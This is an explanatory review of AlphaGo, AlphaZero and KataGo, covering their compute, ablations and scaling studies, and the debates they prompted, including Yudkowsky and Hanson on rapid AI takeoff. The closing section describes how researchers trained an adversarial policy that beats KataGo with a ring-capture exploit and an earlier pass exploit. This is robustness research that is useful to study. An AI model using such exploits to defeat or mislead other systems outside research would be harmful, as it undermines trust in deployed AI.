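| AlphaZero (chess) | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8 | 28–0, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero (shogi) | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | 90–8, 2 draws |

AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by learning from human games and kept some hand-made features. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online.

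AlphaGo Zero needed only four TPUs to play, down from 48, but training took far more hardware. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 newer ones to update the network. Press reports that AlphaZero had "mastered chess in four hours" referred to the point at which it overtook Stockfish. Four hours on the 5,000 game-playing TPUs is 20,000 TPU-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. By then AlphaZero had played about 19 million games, which would take a person playing ten a day roughly 5,000 years.

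DeepMind did not report how many machines played AlphaGo Zero's games, but the compute used can be estimated from the system's design. The larger network has 79 main layers, each applying about 590,000 weights at all 361 points, so evaluating one position takes about 3.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP. If an average game lasted 200 moves, then 29 million games with 1,600 evaluations per move took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Updating the weights took only about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or one part in 500, so nearly all the compute went into playing the games.

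Comparing AlphaZero with Stockfish can also mislead, because the number of positions examined doesn't measure the amount of calculation. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's more selective search arguably more human-like, which is fair as a description of how it picks lines to examine. But evaluating each position took about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP, so AlphaZero's four chips were doing some 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second, perhaps a thousand times as much calculation as Stockfish's 64 processor threads.

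Chess programmers also objected that the match gave Stockfish a fixed minute per move, little memory and no opening book. DeepMind later published the results of a 1,000-game match with normal tournament clocks, though the two programs still ran on different hardware. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, a smaller margin than in the first match.

### What the ablations separate

DeepMind tested how much strength came from search by letting the fully trained AlphaGo Zero network play its favourite move with no lookahead. It then played the other versions at five seconds a move:

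| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 points. If the program examined positions as fast as it did in self-play, it could examine about 20,000 in five seconds, so each tenfold increase in search added about 500 points. Even without search, the later network was nearly as good as the 2015 program with full search on 176 GPUs. Search was still necessary, but much of the computation had moved from the match to the months of training before it, when the network learned by imitating search in millions of games.

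In another test, Silver and colleagues compared four network designs, training each on the same 2 million self-play games and giving each the same search. Switching to a *residual* design, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, gained over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks gained about 600 more, partly because one network runs faster than two and partly because learning each task helps with the other. Since the training games were identical, this gain of some 1,200 points came from better design. At the rate that Thompson and colleagues found for Go programs, the same gain would take almost five tenfold increases in computing power. This conversion is only rough, because the ratings come from different pools and the rate comes from older programs.

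The comparison between human games and self-play is less controlled. DeepMind trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on games from an online Go server. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, against 49.0% for the AlphaGo Zero network after three days of training, but it was worse at predicting who would win those games. AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. Imitating people evidently gives a program a good start but then limits it. However, self-play also used vastly more compute, and DeepMind did not try to match the two amounts. Matching them would have been hard, because extra compute can generate more self-play games but not more human ones.

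### How strength trades against compute in Hex

Each of DeepMind's systems was a single enormous project, so they can't show how strength changes with compute when the method stays fixed. Jones (2021) studied this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using Hex, a game where two players try to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Hex has simple rules, can be played on a board of any size, and already had a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

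Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved 2,800 versions of them during training and rated them using about 700 million games. All this took about 600 GPU-hours, an amount a private individual can rent.

On every board, training with less than some minimum amount of compute produced play no better than random. Above that minimum, the best achievable strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute until play was perfect. Doubling the compute added about 150 points, so a program with twice its opponent's compute would win roughly two games in three. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a contest where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. He wonders whether a Hex program in effect has a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, though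 he concedes that the matching odds may be a coincidence.

Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and the minimum needed for any improvement by four. If the sevenfold rule held up to 19 × 19, which nobody has tested, perfect play there would take some 280 million times the compute it takes on 9 × 9. So with a fixed method, more compute improves play at a predictable rate, but the amount needed rises quickly as the problem grows.

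Jones also measured how training compute substitutes for compute during play. With ten times as much training compute, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. That surprised him, because search during a game seems to take much less compute. His explanation is that search has to deal with only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it may meet.

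Curves this smooth leave little room for sudden insights, at least in Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar compute scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, two other small board games. These experiments can't show how much of AlphaGo's success came from compute, because Jones deliberately held the method constant. They measure how much one method improves with more compute, and a better method can change that relationship.

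### KataGo and the price of a strong Go program

The Go program KataGo shows how much the computing needed to reach a given strength can fall. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street describes it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019). He puts DeepMind's main AlphaZero run in Go at about 41 TPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo, which also started from random play and learned from no human games, surpassed ELF after 19 days on at most 28 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years. That is about one-fiftieth of the computing ELF used, and one machine with eight GPUs can do it in nine weeks.

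Wu repeated the first two days of training with one technique missing at a time and measured how much longer each altered version took to reach the same strength:

| Technique | What it does | Extra training cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the search | Searches deeply on a quarter of moves and quickly on the rest, so that games finish sooner | × 1.37 |
| Forced exploration | Makes the search try unusual moves, then drops the bad ones from the training data | × 1.25 |
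| Global pooling | Lets each part of the network use a summary of the whole board | × 1.60 |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | × 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | Trains it to predict who will hold each point and by how much they will win | × 1.65 |
| Go features | Marks ladders, safe territory and threatened groups, and ends finished games sooner | × 1.55 |

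Training a network to predict who will end up with each point, as well as who will win, gives it feedback on which parts of the board it misjudged, which the final result alone does not provide. Varying the depth of search helps with two conflicting training needs. Learning to predict winners takes many quick games, because each game supplies only one final result, while learning good moves takes deep searches.

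Multiplied together, the six factors reduce the computation needed about 9-fold. Wu thinks this is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more valuable when he stopped the tests. Differences in software probably explain some of the rest of the 50-fold gap. The first four techniques in the table would suit many games and together reduce computation about 3.6-fold. The last two depend on Go and reduce it about 2.6-fold, although Wu points out that predicting the parts of a result has wider uses.

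This fits poorly with a strict reading of Sutton's lesson, since knowledge of Go still reduced the compute needed by a good deal two years after AlphaZero had done without it. KataGo still went on to use more compute. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the run that beat ELF took 513 GPU-days, while KataGo's later and stronger networks have used over 15,000, about 29 times as much.

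### What the compute paid for

All these systems needed compute for two things, practice games and lookahead. Jones's programs learned nothing until they had received a minimum amount of training, and even KataGo needed 4.2 million games to beat ELF. A researcher who had thought of AlphaGo Zero's loop in 1997 could not have used it on a full-sized board, because the 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP required would have occupied the fastest supercomputer of the time for thousands of years.

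But adding compute to the older methods would not have produced these systems. Tree search with hand-made rules had run on ever faster machines for a decade without reaching professional level. The merged residual network brought gains on identical training games, and KataGo achieved its gains on identical chips. Few others could have paid for the Google hardware behind AlphaGo's victory in 2016, but by 2019 an individual programmer with good ideas and a small fraction of that hardware could train a stronger player than Facebook had with 2,000 GPUs. He had the advantage of knowing from DeepMind's expensive runs that the approach worked.

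The money spent on each training run also produced skill at only one game. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself but learned nothing it could use in shogi, where it started again from random moves. Only the program that DeepMind's researchers had written carried over, so it matters how much they had put into it.

### Marcus's objection to the blank slate

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, and without human knowledge. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, disputes this. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats the thinking of any person or machine as a function of four things:

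$$\text{cognition}=f(a,r,k,e)$$

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate *r* and *k* would be zero, *a* would be little more than a rule for adjusting weights after a reward, and experience would do the rest. Marcus finds a good deal more than that in DeepMind's programs:

- Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers wrote and no program learned
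- convolution, the image-recognition design that Brooks later cited against Sutton
- the rules of the game and the layout of the board
- AlphaGo Zero's use of rotations and reflections, and the decision to leave them out for chess

He adds that ten of the paper's seventeen authors had worked on the earlier AlphaGo and that one of them was Fan Hui. The designers knew well what a Go program needs.

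Few of these facts are disputed. DeepMind's paper lists the rules, the scoring method, the grid-shaped input and the symmetries as knowledge that AlphaGo Zero used. The phrase "without human knowledge" was true in the sense that nobody gave the program human strategy, such as which openings were good. DeepMind concluded that learning from experience works even in the most challenging domains, while Marcus concludes that it works when somebody has built in the right machinery. As evidence, he cites DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games, which had no tree search and no built-in rules. He suspects that DeepMind tried that program on Go and that it failed, but he offers no evidence that anyone tried.

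Marcus also wrote that a person can switch to a board of another size without starting again, while DeepMind's system might need retraining from scratch. That was true of AlphaGo Zero, whose last layers had a fixed number of connections for 361 points. But Wu's KataGo uses one network for every size from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19 and for several versions of the rules, so the limitation came from AlphaGo Zero's design and had little to do with learning from self-play. Marcus was wrong if he meant that such programs must be tied to one board. He was right that people adapt with far less practice, since KataGo had practised on all those sizes and Wu built the scaling for board width into its layers, whereas a person can play sensibly on an unfamiliar board straight away.

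MuZero is a more serious test of Marcus's argument. He had predicted that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing programs. MuZero handled both with one algorithm and without being given the games' rules to plan with. In Marcus's terms, DeepMind reduced *k* and left the system to learn the rest from experience, but did not reduce *a* or *r*. MuZero kept tree search and convolution, and its three-part design builds in the assumption that planning means predicting what an action leads to. His prediction therefore held up fairly well for general machinery, but not for game-specific knowledge.

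That supports Marcus less than it seems to, because almost none of his opponents want *a* to be zero. Marcus himself cites the no-free-lunch theorem to show that it can't be. Sutton also recommends building in search and learning, which are what MuZero kept. The two sides disagree about what else to build in. Marcus proposed ten candidates, including representations of objects, sets and places, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. In a 2017 debate, Yann LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be built in.

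Marcus admits that this positive half of his case is weaker, because nobody had systematically tested which built-in knowledge helps across many kinds of problems. Wu's experiments are a small test of this kind, limited to Go. Training KataGo without its Go features took about 55% more computation, but the program still learned to play.

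## What the Go victories were taken to show about general intelligence

Marcus's dispute with DeepMind was about how much its researchers had built into AlphaGo Zero. Others cared more about what the program's success implied for AI beyond board games. The best-known exchange was between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated in 2008 whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought one could, through an AI repeatedly improving its own design, a scenario now known as "foom". Hanson expected slower progress, spread across many firms.

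### Yudkowsky's argument from Go

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written during the match with Lee, Yudkowsky (2016) claimed AlphaGo as evidence for his side. He argued that one company had a big insight and leapt past everyone else, apparently without help from the firms that sold Go programs. The insight also applied beyond Go, since AlphaGo used similar technology to DeepMind's Atari player, which had learned dozens of video games from screen pixels with no adjustment for each game. When Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky warned that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs".

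AlphaGo Zero gave him a stronger case. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, grants that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but his argument doesn't need it to be one. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If Hanson is right, skill in a field depends mainly on knowledge accumulated over a long time and on specialised components from many firms.
2. A simple program from a single laboratory should therefore not overtake a field quickly, least of all by ignoring what people know about it.
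3. AlphaGo Zero did exactly this. It discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better than its predecessors, and within about two years Go programs had gone from no threat to professionals to far beyond them.
4. It managed this without redesigning itself, and without whatever makes people so much more general than AlphaGo. An AI that had those advantages should gain even faster, and in more fields at once.

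The third premise is mostly right, but AlphaGo Zero's three days of training make its learning look quicker than it was. It played 4.9 million games in that time, on far more hardware than the four TPUs Yudkowsky mentions. A commenter on his post estimated that a keen player, at two games a day for 60 years, plays about 44,000. With 120 million players in history, that makes some five trillion games, so AlphaGo Zero played about a millionth as many games as humanity has, but over 100 times as many as one person plays in a lifetime. Other commenters thought counting games was a mistake, since strong players learn mostly by solving problems and analysing positions.

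Yudkowsky expected the reply that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice. He answered that people had the same advantage and still took centuries to develop their skill at the game. He thought Hanson's side might now say that the real world is full of hard-won facts that no AI could absorb quickly. If so, he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

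### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that far outperformed people at particular tasks, such as sorting routines for ordering lists and linear regression for making predictions from data. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. But all the earlier tools together had come nowhere near general intelligence, and he saw no reason to think that adding this one would be enough. Most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and the hard part is managing the complexity. He expected a broadly competent machine to be like that too, in which case no laboratory could pull far ahead by finding one more tool.

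He also thought that a machine able to do most of the work in an economy would resemble a nation more than a firm. A small, secretive team can transform a single product, such as a Go program, but a nation makes so many things that one invention rarely changes its output much.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson conceded that AlphaGo was a "lump", a bigger jump than steady progress by every team would produce. But he thought it was in line with the jumps of the previous 70 years of computing. He still expected human-level AI to take at least a century.

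How much AlphaGo Zero should move someone between these views depends on how surprising it was under each. Let *Y* be Yudkowsky's view, *H* Hanson's, and *E* the event that one laboratory's simple program quickly surpasses all human knowledge of Go. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(Y\mid E)}{P(H\mid E)}=\frac{P(Y)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid Y)}{P(E\mid H)}$$

Suppose *E* had a 20% chance if Yudkowsky was right and a 5% chance if Hanson was. Then *E* multiplies the odds of Yudkowsky's view against Hanson's by four, even though both would have bet against it. Yudkowsky admits that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. Hanson in effect argues that 5% is too low. If simple tools master individual tasks every so often, *E* might have had a 15% chance on his view, and it would multiply the odds by only about 1.3.

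Hanson's figure seems closer for Go alone. His theory was about broad systems and allowed for brilliant narrow ones. The evidence became a little stronger two months later, when AlphaZero used the same method for chess and shogi.

### What would have settled it

Hanson said what would change his mind. He wrote that the best evidence about whether broad ability needs complexity is the complexity of systems that have broad ability. These arguably include the human brain, and would include broad AI systems once they existed. He also asked for a dataset of software projects showing that some kinds of AI project produced bigger and more general jumps than ordinary software did.

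Yudkowsky and Hanson already disagreed about what sets people apart from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thinks an improvement in the design of the brain made human intelligence far more general. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post sided with Hanson, citing Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. The commenter said that three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most tests of thinking, and clearly better only at learning from others.

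This doesn't settle the matter, because the ability to learn from others must come from something in the brain. If a modest change in the brain's design allowed people to absorb a whole culture, a modest change might do the same for a machine. AlphaGo Zero provides no evidence about this, because it didn't learn from human culture.

### Why winning at Go need not take general intelligence

The computer scientist Michael Littman (2016), in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, argued that a specialised machine will eventually beat people at any well-defined task, because people have many abilities that don't help with the task and act as overhead. A hoe, for example, digs better than a hand but can't hold a spear. By this reasoning, a narrow machine would be expected to win at Go, so a victory isn't evidence of a general one. Littman thinks human intelligence is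 distinctive because it keeps changing the goals and the measures of success.

His argument applies better to the trained programs than to the method that produced them. AlphaZero's chess network could only play chess, but a general learning method had trained it to beat Stockfish, which programmers had refined for chess over many years.

Go also has features that make it unusually easy for this method. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and former professional card player, listed several in a comment on Yudkowsky's post:

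- The rules are exact, and nothing happens by chance.
- Both players see everything.
- A program can list every legal move and assess each one.
- The game ends in a clear win or loss, with no intermediate goals to define.
- The position on the board contains nearly everything a player needs to know, so the program can mostly ignore how it arose.

Chess has the same features as those on the list, so Mowshowitz predicted that the method would work there with almost no changes. Another commenter suspected that chess programs would play best without a neural network. AlphaZero proved Mowshowitz right within weeks. He was less sure about poker, where players hide their cards and a program that trains against itself may learn habits that others can exploit. Two programs had already beaten professionals at two-player poker, but they used techniques designed for hidden information.

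Few jobs have many of these features. A doctor acts on incomplete information, can't list every possible treatment plan and may wait years to learn whether the chosen one worked.

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) argues that people misjudge AI by assuming that a system which performs a task well also has the wider competence a person would usually have. Chess programs outperformed everyone, he wrote, but they couldn't explain why a move was good or teach anyone to play. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) gives the example of a person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park. We assume that this person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a baby can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption without any of this knowledge.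 Brooks adds that a good human player can adapt to a small change in the rules, but AlphaGo could not have.

Some words make the same mistake more likely. Brooks uses Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words with many meanings, such as *learn* and *play*. "Creative" became another after the second game against Lee, when AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators. Dean (2026) reports in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers found the program had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move, and that Lee said it had convinced him AlphaGo was creative. The move is good evidence that AlphaGo had gone beyond imitating people, but it is no evidence that the program could have had an original idea about anything other than Go.

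Several of Brooks's examples are out of date. Current language models can answer his Frisbee questions, and they easily pass his test of understanding a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. His advice about inferring competence from performance has held up better, because these models can also have one skill without the others a person would have. He took the ability to explain a move as a sign of competence at chess, but Princeton's Queen now explains moves using a language model that can barely play.

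Jean-Christophe Baillie, founder of the video-game company Novaquark, set the most demanding standard. Synced's *Why AlphaGo is not AI* summarises his view that a general intelligence must make sense of the world for itself, without being limited by its designer. He thinks this requires four things: a way to structure information, a way to link it to the world, a culture in which to share meanings, and a motive to act, such as curiosity. In his view, deep learning deals well only with the first. He says there is no AI without robotics because he thinks the second requires a body.

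Baillie's argument draws on a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary will only get from one unknown symbol to another. AlphaGo avoids this problem inside the game, because the rules fully determine what a stone does and who has won, but Baillie points out that its symbols mean nothing outside Go. Language models are evidence against the claim that a machine needs a body to become broadly capable, since they did so by learning mostly from text. Baillie could answer that they still don't mean anything by what they write. He may be right, but then his standard no longer predicts what a machine without a body will be unable to do.

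### Nielsen and the bottling of intuition

In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* (March 2016), Michael Nielsen asked whether the techniques behind AlphaGo would be useful for anything else. Deep Blue's had not been, and he thought the difference lay in how each program judged a position. Deep Blue combined search with a hand-built formula for judging positions, an approach he thought was not very different from that of many programs written in the 1960s. Good Go players judge positions by a feeling for "good shape" that nobody had managed to write down as a formula. AlphaGo's networks acquired something very like that feeling from 150,000 human games and extensive self-play.

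Neural networks were doing similar things elsewhere, and one had learned to redraw a photograph of the Eiffel Tower in the style of van Gogh. Nielsen therefore saw AlphaGo as the leading edge of a wider development rather than a breakthrough in itself. He wondered whether networks might soon capture the intuition behind mathematical proofs, stories and good explanations.

He warned that general AI wasn't necessarily close just because AlphaGo had added intuition to the logic computers already had. "Intuition" covers many different abilities, and success with one doesn't guarantee success with the rest. Neural networks also needed far more examples than people do to learn, and researchers could make an excellent image-recognition network misclassify a picture with changes too small for a person to notice.

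Nielsen's forecast has probably held up best of those made during those two years. Neural networks now write proofs, stories and explanations. But he was predicting the spread of neural networks, and AlphaGo was only one example of what they could do, so the forecast's success does not show whether AlphaGo's own methods spread.

### Which methods left the board

Hassabis has long presented Go as preparation for science. Soha's *Từ "Nước đi 37" chấn động toàn cầu* contains what appears to be a Vietnamese version of his anniversary essay. In it, he says AlphaGo was a sign that DeepMind had the techniques it needed to start on real scientific problems. DeepMind first took on protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. Its AlphaFold system largely solved this problem in 2020, and the work earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

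But AlphaFold used little of what distinguished AlphaGo. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment, together with the sequences of related proteins. It didn't play against an opponent or use tree search. It did learn from some of its own more confident predictions, but no set of rules could determine whether those were correct, as the rules of Go determine who won. Checking them takes laboratory work, often over months. The two projects shared deep learning, a well-funded team and the confidence that came from winning at Go.

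Mathematics was a closer fit for game-playing methods. In AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, the "position" is whatever remains to be proved and a "move" is one step in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean checks each step by fixed rules, so the check is as reliable as the result of a game. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and a tree search. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), it started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth, enough for a silver medal. But people first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the program took up to three days to solve some of them.

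A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard while working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. This counts somewhat against Littman's rule that the specialist wins, but the comparison is imperfect because the general models had the benefit of an extra year of progress.

Models like these learn to reason partly by reinforcement, which is where people most often see AlphaGo's influence. One of the few whose developers published the method is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program checks each against the known solution. Suppose it writes eight answers and two are right. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer then gets a score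 of

$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.43}\approx 1.7$$

and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek reported that an early version trained in this way went from 15.6% to 71% on a demanding American mathematics contest.

Training a language model by trying, checking and reinforcing follows the same principle as AlphaGo Zero, but the feedback is much cruder. Every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same score, so blunders in a correct answer are rewarded too. In his introduction to *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode about building AlphaGo from scratch, Patel points out that a model may write more than 100,000 tokens, and training has to identify which of them earned the reward. AlphaGo's tree search, by contrast, provides a better move to imitate at every turn.

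DeepSeek tried to use tree search too, but gave up. A language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens at every step, compared with about 250 moves in Go. DeepSeek also struggled to train a network to judge half-finished answers. Reasoning models do search in a looser sense, by writing out an approach and going back when it fails.

| Part of AlphaGo Zero | AlphaFold | AlphaProof | DeepSeek-R1 |
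|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning from results that a program can check | No | Yes | Yes |
| Network that judges unfinished positions | No | Yes | No |
| Tree search | No | Yes | Tried and dropped |
| Learning without human examples | No | No | No |

The bottom row is awkward for Yudkowsky's argument. He was most impressed that AlphaGo Zero did without human knowledge, but all three of these systems used it. A commenter on his post predicted this in 2017. The commenter wrote that everything there is to know about Go follows from the rules, but that most of what a general AI knows will have to come from what people have told it, just as most people's knowledge of China does.

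### Silver and Sutton on the gap between games and reality

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton acknowledge that agents trained on games "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Language models crossed that gap by learning from human writing, which includes examples of a huge variety of tasks, and most researchers switched to working on them. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes an accompanying chart, a sketch not based on measurements, in which interest in reinforcement learning peaks around AlphaZero, dips, and recovers with AlphaProof.

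Silver and Sutton argue that something was lost in the move, because a system that imitates people, or that people grade, can't discover a strategy its teachers fail to appreciate. They want agents that learn over years from *grounded* rewards, meaning signals from the world. A fitness assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. This resembles Baillie's demand for a link to the world, although Silver and Sutton would accept a digital connection instead of a body.

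They also cite the hypothesis that a single reward may be enough to produce broad intelligence, provided that the environment is complex enough to require many skills. If that is right, AlphaGo was narrow because Go requires only skill at Go, and the same kind of learning might produce broader abilities in a more complex environment. The Go victories are compatible with this hypothesis but can't support it, because Go is not such an environment.

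Extending the method to a richer world is harder than the examples suggest. A program can score a finished game of Go immediately, while Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a drug trial has to run its full length. Winning is also the actual goal in Go, whereas exam results are an imperfect measure of learning, since a tutor could raise them by drilling past papers. Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user's feedback correct the reward as the agent learns, but that brings back some of the human judgement they hoped to do without. AlphaProof, their best evidence, had an exact checker for its proofs and still started from human proofs.

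Claims about the match were bolder by its tenth anniversary. Segye Ilbo's *이세돌-데미스 하사비스, 알파고 대국 이후 10년만 재회* (2026) reports that Hassabis, reunited with Lee in Seoul, called it the event that opened the modern AI era. That fairly describes its effect on the public, especially in East Asia, but it is doubtful as technical history because language models descend from work on predicting text that needed neither self-play nor tree search. Lee spoke mostly about Go, saying in The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026) that AlphaGo changed the game's core concepts and made him feel that players had been "frogs in a well".

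Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, is more restrained. She calls AlphaGo a narrow system built from "fairly standard pieces", most of them familiar to her students, and basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called it a very simple program. Yudkowsky could cite this as evidence of how far a simple design can go, but so could Hanson, who had described AlphaGo Zero as a new tool built from old ones, in support of his own view.

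### What language models did to both theories

Language models are the broad systems whose complexity Hanson had proposed to examine. Their basic design is simple. GPT-3 has 96 layers, built almost identically and trained to predict the next token. A few years after Yudkowsky's post appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, commented that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A standard network with a great deal of compute had beaten many specialised programs at their own tasks without further training for them.

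In 2021 Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own position had been. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity systems needed to generalise, and by how fast they improved with more compute.

Hanson's test supports Yudkowsky when applied to the network's design. The result is less clear for the finished system, because GPT-3 also contains 175 billion learned weights, and nobody knows how simple the procedures stored in them are. Hanson could say that the weights contain the many specialised tools he expected, and that training, rather than engineers, assembled them. That would defend his view of intelligence but not his economics, in which many firms had to build and trade the tools.

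Some people who followed the debate object that language models contradict both positions rather than falling between them, which seems right. Yudkowsky had said that humanity's accumulated skills were "crap", yet the first broad systems got their breadth by absorbing them. He had also expected a decisive insight to put one project far ahead, but Kokotajlo later judged that GPT-3 had led by only a year or two, and progress since has come largely from spending that several companies could match. Hanson had expected broad ability to arrive field by field, through many separate products, but one network acquired much of it at once. Yudkowsky had asked his opponents to write down the assumption that no AI could quickly absorb what people had taken centuries to learn. That assumption failed for whatever people had put into writing, though it may still hold for skills they hadn't.

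Yudkowsky also moved away from his 2008 position. He reasoned that if more compute alone can take a system to human level or somewhat beyond, large gains can come well before any AI starts redesigning itself. He thought this made it more plausible that the world would have very capable but not yet superintelligent machines for some time.

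## How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

During AlphaGo's match with Lee, Yudkowsky guessed that the program was "superhuman with bugs". In 2022 a team that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave found a serious bug in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*).

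The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before a move, as it does for AlphaGo Zero. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits a move.

### An opponent trained for one victim

The team trained a much smaller network, the *adversary*, on games against a copy of KataGo that could not adapt, rather than through self-play. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because its purpose was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the team needed to be able to run KataGo on any position but did not need to see its weights.

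The adversary started from random weights and would have learned little from losing every game to a much stronger program, so it first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version. After it reached the newest version, it kept training as that version used more and more search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. It trained with 0.13% of KataGo's compute and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. But those wins depended on a computer Go scoring rule that counts stray stones human players would normally agree to remove, so this exploit reveals little about KataGo's skill.

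The team blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. Training a second adversary against the restricted KataGo produced a different attack, which also worked without the restriction:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
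| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Training this adversary took 10 to 14% as much compute as training KataGo, depending on the estimate for KataGo. It did not become a good Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played the public online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The ratings in the paper imply a gap of well over 2,000 Elo points between such a player and KataGo at 4,096 visits, which would give the adversary less than one win in 100,000 games. The Elo formula fails here because it assumes that a player who beats a stronger player will also beat a weaker one, but the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

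People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a popular Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several more leading programs the same way.

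### How the ring works

The attack begins when KataGo surrounds a small group of the adversary's stones, and its own stones join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its *liberties*, the empty points next to it, one at a time. Filling the last one removes the whole ring from the board, which usually decides the game.

KataGo normally has plenty of time to prevent this by capturing the small group inside the ring. In a simplified case, the inner group has three liberties, the ring has five separate liberties, and each side can fill only the other's. An amateur who knows the rules can work out the result by counting. If it is KataGo's turn, it can play elsewhere twice and still capture the inner group first, but if it plays elsewhere a third time, it loses the race by one move.

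KataGo plays as if the ring were safe. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that the estimate can stay high for many moves after the ring can no longer be saved.
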